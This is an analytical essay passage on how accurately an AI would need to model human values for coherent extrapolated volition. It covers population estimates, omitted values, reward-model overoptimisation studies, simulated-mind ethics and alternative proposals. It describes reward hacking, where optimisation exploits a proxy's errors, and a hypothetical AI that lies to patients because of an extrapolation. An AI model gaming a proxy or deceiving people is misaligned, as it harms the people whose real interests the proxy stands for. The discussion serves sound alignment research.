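Yudkowsky's example of a precise enough answer was 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition. An AI could reach this precision without predicting individuals very well. Suppose that 80% of people would agree, and that the AI has a 75% hit rate both for people who would agree and for people who wouldn't. It will correctly count three quarters of those who would agree, and mistakenly count a quarter of the rest:

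0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

The raw count of 65% is far too low, but anyone who knows the error rate can correct it:

true share = (raw count − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate) = (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.80

The correction also magnifies the random variation in the count, so a worse predictor needs a larger sample to give the same interval:

| Hit rate for each person | Raw count | People needed for 78% to 82% with 99% confidence |
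|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2,700 |
| 75% | 65% | 15,000 |
| 55% | 53% | 410,000 |

Even a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip would be accurate enough, provided the people are a random sample and the errors are independent. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that a crude model could be enough.

But the correction works only if the AI knows its error rate. Suppose the true share is 80%, and the AI believes that its hit rate is 75% when it is really 70%. The raw count will be 62%, and the corrected answer will be (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 74%. Modelling more people doesn't help, because it only narrows the spread around 74%. With 15,000 people, the AI would be 99% confident that the share was between 72% and 76%. A rule to stop when the spread is too great wouldn't catch the error, because the spread is small.

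Keeping the corrected answer between 78% and 82% would require an estimate of the AI's hit rate that is accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points. Researchers could get that estimate for ordinary survey questions by checking about 4,500 predictions against people's real answers, but CEV needs predictions of what people would want after long reflection, and there are no real answers to check those against.

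The errors may also favour one answer. Suppose the AI is right about 78% of the people who would agree and 63% of those who wouldn't. It is still right about 75% of people overall, but the same correction now gives 90%. Language-model twins, with their shared political leanings, make this kind of error.

Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would therefore have to estimate how strongly people want things, which is harder to infer from their choices than which option they prefer.

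### Values that the model leaves out

An AI still gives some weight to a value that its model measures badly, but it gives none to a value that the model leaves out. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who try to give an AI ten human drives out of, say, 245. They copy the ten slightly wrong, which causes some trouble, but the AI disregards the other 235. For example, it might keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

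How much damage an omission does depends on whether other things can make up for what is missing. Suppose Fred cares equally about ten things, and an AI divides a fixed budget between them. It might overestimate the importance of five of them by 30% and underestimate the other five by 30%, or it might get nine exactly right and leave out the tenth. We can measure how well off Fred is by adding up the square roots of the ten amounts, so that more of one thing can compensate for less of another. Or we can multiply the ten amounts together and take the tenth root, so that having none of one thing ruins everything. If the AI uses the right formula in each case, Fred loses this much compared with the best possible division:

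| | All ten weights wrong by 30% | One value left out |
|---|---|---|
| Other things can compensate | 4% | 5% |
| Each thing is essential | 5% | 100% |

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the story of King Midas to illustrate why nobody can write down a complete list of human values. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, but no amount of gold can make up for having no food. Someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and the list keeps growing as they think about it. They would also have to decide how much each item counts. Many of their values are implicit, so they couldn't list them.

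In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce whatever moral theory people give it, exactly as stated. A genie told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. It could do this even with a perfect model of what everyone wants, because the instruction leaves out people's wish not to have their desires changed to make them easier to satisfy.

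Heylighen thinks language models largely avoid this problem because they learn human values from their training text, including values nobody has thought to list. This is a good reply to the worry about an incomplete list. But a model that includes a value can still give it the wrong weight, and an AI may act on a score that reflects only part of what the model has learned.

### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

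An AI that searches hard for the option that a model of human values scores highest is likely to find one that the model overrates. AI developers have run into this problem with reward models, which are coarse models of human preferences. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

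In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect model of human preferences. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones, called proxies, on labels it produced. In one set of experiments, they generated n answers to each request, kept the one that the proxy scored highest, and recorded the stand-in's score for it. As n increased, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell.

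The stand-in's score followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones, so it grows with n. The number α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo the benefit. The score peaks when d is α/2β and falls back to its starting level when d is twice that. If selecting from 33 answers gave the highest score, for example, selecting from about 67,000 would be no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues came up with the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

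Ordinary noise doesn't explain why the score fell. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Then:

expected true score = proxy's score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true scores and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, an answer that the proxy scores at 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that it scores at 8 is worth 4. The answers are worse than the proxy suggests, but choosing a higher score never makes things worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had some other kind of error.

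A constant error wouldn't explain the fall either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer comes first. A model's errors do the most damage when they are largest for the answers the search favours.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model can produce three answers:

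| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy slightly overrates the bad answer because part of its score depends on an irrelevant feature. By the usual test it is still an excellent predictor. If the language model gives two different answers, the proxy prefers the better one 92% of the time. But if we generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, we get these results:

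| Answers to choose from | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row. A larger set of answers is more likely to include the bad one, and the proxy picks it whenever it is there.

This is a good argument for Yudkowsky's preference for an acceptable outcome over the best one. If we accept the first answer that the proxy scores above 0.6, the average quality is 0.88, which is higher than we can get by picking the top-scoring answer from any number of answers. The bad answer also scores above 0.6, but it is rare. The argument depends on the threshold, though, because if we accept only scores above 0.63, we get the bad answer every time.

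Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when rewards were based on scoring rubrics. In a medical task, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

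Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Roughly, the largest possible improvement is proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the optimised model may move from the original, measured by KL divergence. Once K is larger than log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

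The formula suggests that the number of comparisons needed rises very quickly with accuracy. To double the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support, log M has to be four times as large, which takes 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so that judging some answers reveals nothing about the rest. Human values presumably have more structure than that, which might make them easier to learn. But Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on real text, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted very well.

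These experiments involve chatbots' answers and use a model in place of human judgement. An AI with more options could find much worse errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that pursues a proxy because its designers' real preferences are too complex to write down. Aouad and colleagues conclude that catastrophe is highly probable when the agent can choose from a very large range of outcomes. An AI deciding humanity's future would have such a range, so a model of human values good enough to predict most people's choices could still be far too inaccurate to optimise.

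### When a simulation might be a person

Adding detail to a model can remove some of its errors, but there may be a moral limit on how much detail it should have. A detailed enough simulation of Ann might be a person, who could suffer during the AI's experiments and die when they ended. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls harming simulated minds "mind crime". One of his examples is an AI that creates huge numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, then destroys them when they are no longer useful.

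If an AI extrapolating humanity's wishes on one question needed 15,000 simulated people, and ran each simulation 100 times to see how much the answers varied, it would create 1.5 million lives, each perhaps lasting decades.

Yudkowsky first replies that people imagine and predict one another all the time without creating new people, so at least some models are safe. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, he proposed a test that an AI could apply to a simulation before running it. The test could wrongly reject simulations that aren't people, as long as it never approved one that is. The AI could then use only the models that passed, without anyone needing a complete theory of consciousness.

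Yudkowsky accepts that keeping the simulations below the level of a person may limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals. As the calculation for a population showed, this might not matter much if the extra errors were random. But he also worries that it could bias the results. If the test rejected every model that represented grief in detail, the AI might consistently underestimate how much people mind losing one another, and modelling more people wouldn't correct this.

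The restriction could also prevent the AI from learning which simulations humanity would count as people, the question it most needs to answer. To learn this, it might have to model people thinking hard about consciousness, and the test might reject those models. Yudkowsky had no solution in 2004 and told readers to ask him again in a year.

Another possible reply is that no computer simulation can feel anything. Heylighen argues that feelings evolved in living things that have to keep themselves alive, and that language models can't suffer because they have no vulnerable body to maintain. If he is right, a digital twin is safe to use however well it imitates Ann. The argument is less reassuring about a whole brain emulation, which might also simulate her body, with its hunger and fear of death. Someone who shares Heylighen's view could answer that a simulated body isn't really at risk of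 dying, but this is hard to be sure of, and being wrong would be terrible.

Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about a simulated person's conclusions without running the simulation. That would also avoid the problem, but perhaps only for conclusions that are easy to foresee. To reach the others, the AI might end up running the simulation.

### Ways to need less accuracy

**Asking people.** An AI that can ask Fred which box he wants, and show him what is inside, doesn't need to predict his answer. But people only have time to answer a tiny share of the possible questions. For example, twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million different cities, which make about 550 billion pairs to compare.

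Someone therefore has to choose the questions, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether Ann values integrity, for example, one might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. But only someone who already understood integrity would know to ask about these cases. Edelman and colleagues add that, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell whether a person wanted something themselves or merely accepted the AI's suggestion.

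Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this a real improvement on asking for immediate reactions, but only a partial one, because existing beliefs can still distort the answers. Asking also can't replace long-range extrapolation, where people don't yet understand the question.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel proposes that an AI look for a single set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets people hold now. The AI wouldn't have to predict how anyone would change. Goertzel thinks that researchers could already try the method on simple artificial agents, and that its results would change as humanity did.

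The result depends heavily on how the AI averages people's wishes. Suppose 70 villagers want to cut down a wood and 30 want to keep all of it. If the AI minimises the average distance from their wishes, it keeps none of the wood. If it minimises the average squared distance, it keeps 30%, and higher powers bring the answer closer to half. Goertzel accepts that people would argue about such choices, but expects a precise version of CEV to involve just as many. A reader added that a minority's strong desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, which a simple average would miss.

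The AI would still have to work out what people's present goals are. Goertzel hopes that brain scans will eventually show this, but someone would have to decide which brain activity counts as a goal and which as a mistake. The greatest drawback is that the method does little to correct people's goals. Goertzel says that Fred's volition, in the ordinary sense, is to kill Steve, and he admits that his method would inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV. He suggests that the AI could use only the goals people have when they are in a reflective mood. This would exclude some of their rage, but it involves far less reflection than Yudkowsky had in mind.

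Edelman and colleagues want to replace rankings and slogans with what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. They describe a project by Klingefjord and colleagues that asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Asking only for a preference would have divided people into two camps. Instead, a language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive.

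If this works, it should make a model of values safer to optimise, because it removes some of the irrelevant signals that an AI could exploit. Recording people's reasons would also help in applying their values to new situations, as a patient's reason for refusing a ventilator does. But Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built any. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value, and whatever the definition excludes gets no weight. Edelman and colleagues would like to filter out addictions, passing fads and tastes. Few people would object to leaving out addictions, but ignoring someone's tastes could make their life quite unpleasant.

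**Fixed standards.** Kazeev and Phan want an AI to solve people's problems competently while always remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful, even where this conflicts with people's preferences. They chose these standards because they make almost any goal easier to achieve, and because developers can test for them now, for example by comparing an AI's forecasts with what happens. They point out that CEV, by contrast, "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem".

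A fixed standard also limits the damage from a bad extrapolation. Suppose an AI concludes that people would, on reflection, want it to lie to patients about their chances, because hopeful patients take their medicine more reliably. Under CEV it would lie, even if the conclusion came from an error in its model. Kazeev and Phan's AI would not lie, because it isn't allowed to trade honesty for better health.

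The drawbacks are that people can't overrule the standards even when they have good reason to, and that the standards can conflict. If a law requires an AI to make a false statement, the AI can't be both honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan think it should usually refuse to discuss the subject, but if a government insists on the statement, the developer has to obey or leave the country. They also accept that an AI with absolute standards of honesty would lose its users to a less strict one, so they would settle for standards somewhat higher than those of the surrounding society.

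Their standards also leave most decisions open. An honest, accurate and law-abiding AI could help to build either a motorway or a nature reserve. Kazeev and Phan leave such choices to people's own values. They judge an AI's competence by how well it serves the user's goal, so the AI still has to find out what that goal is. They also recommend research on systems that learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences", which is what Fred's friend had to work out about the two boxes.
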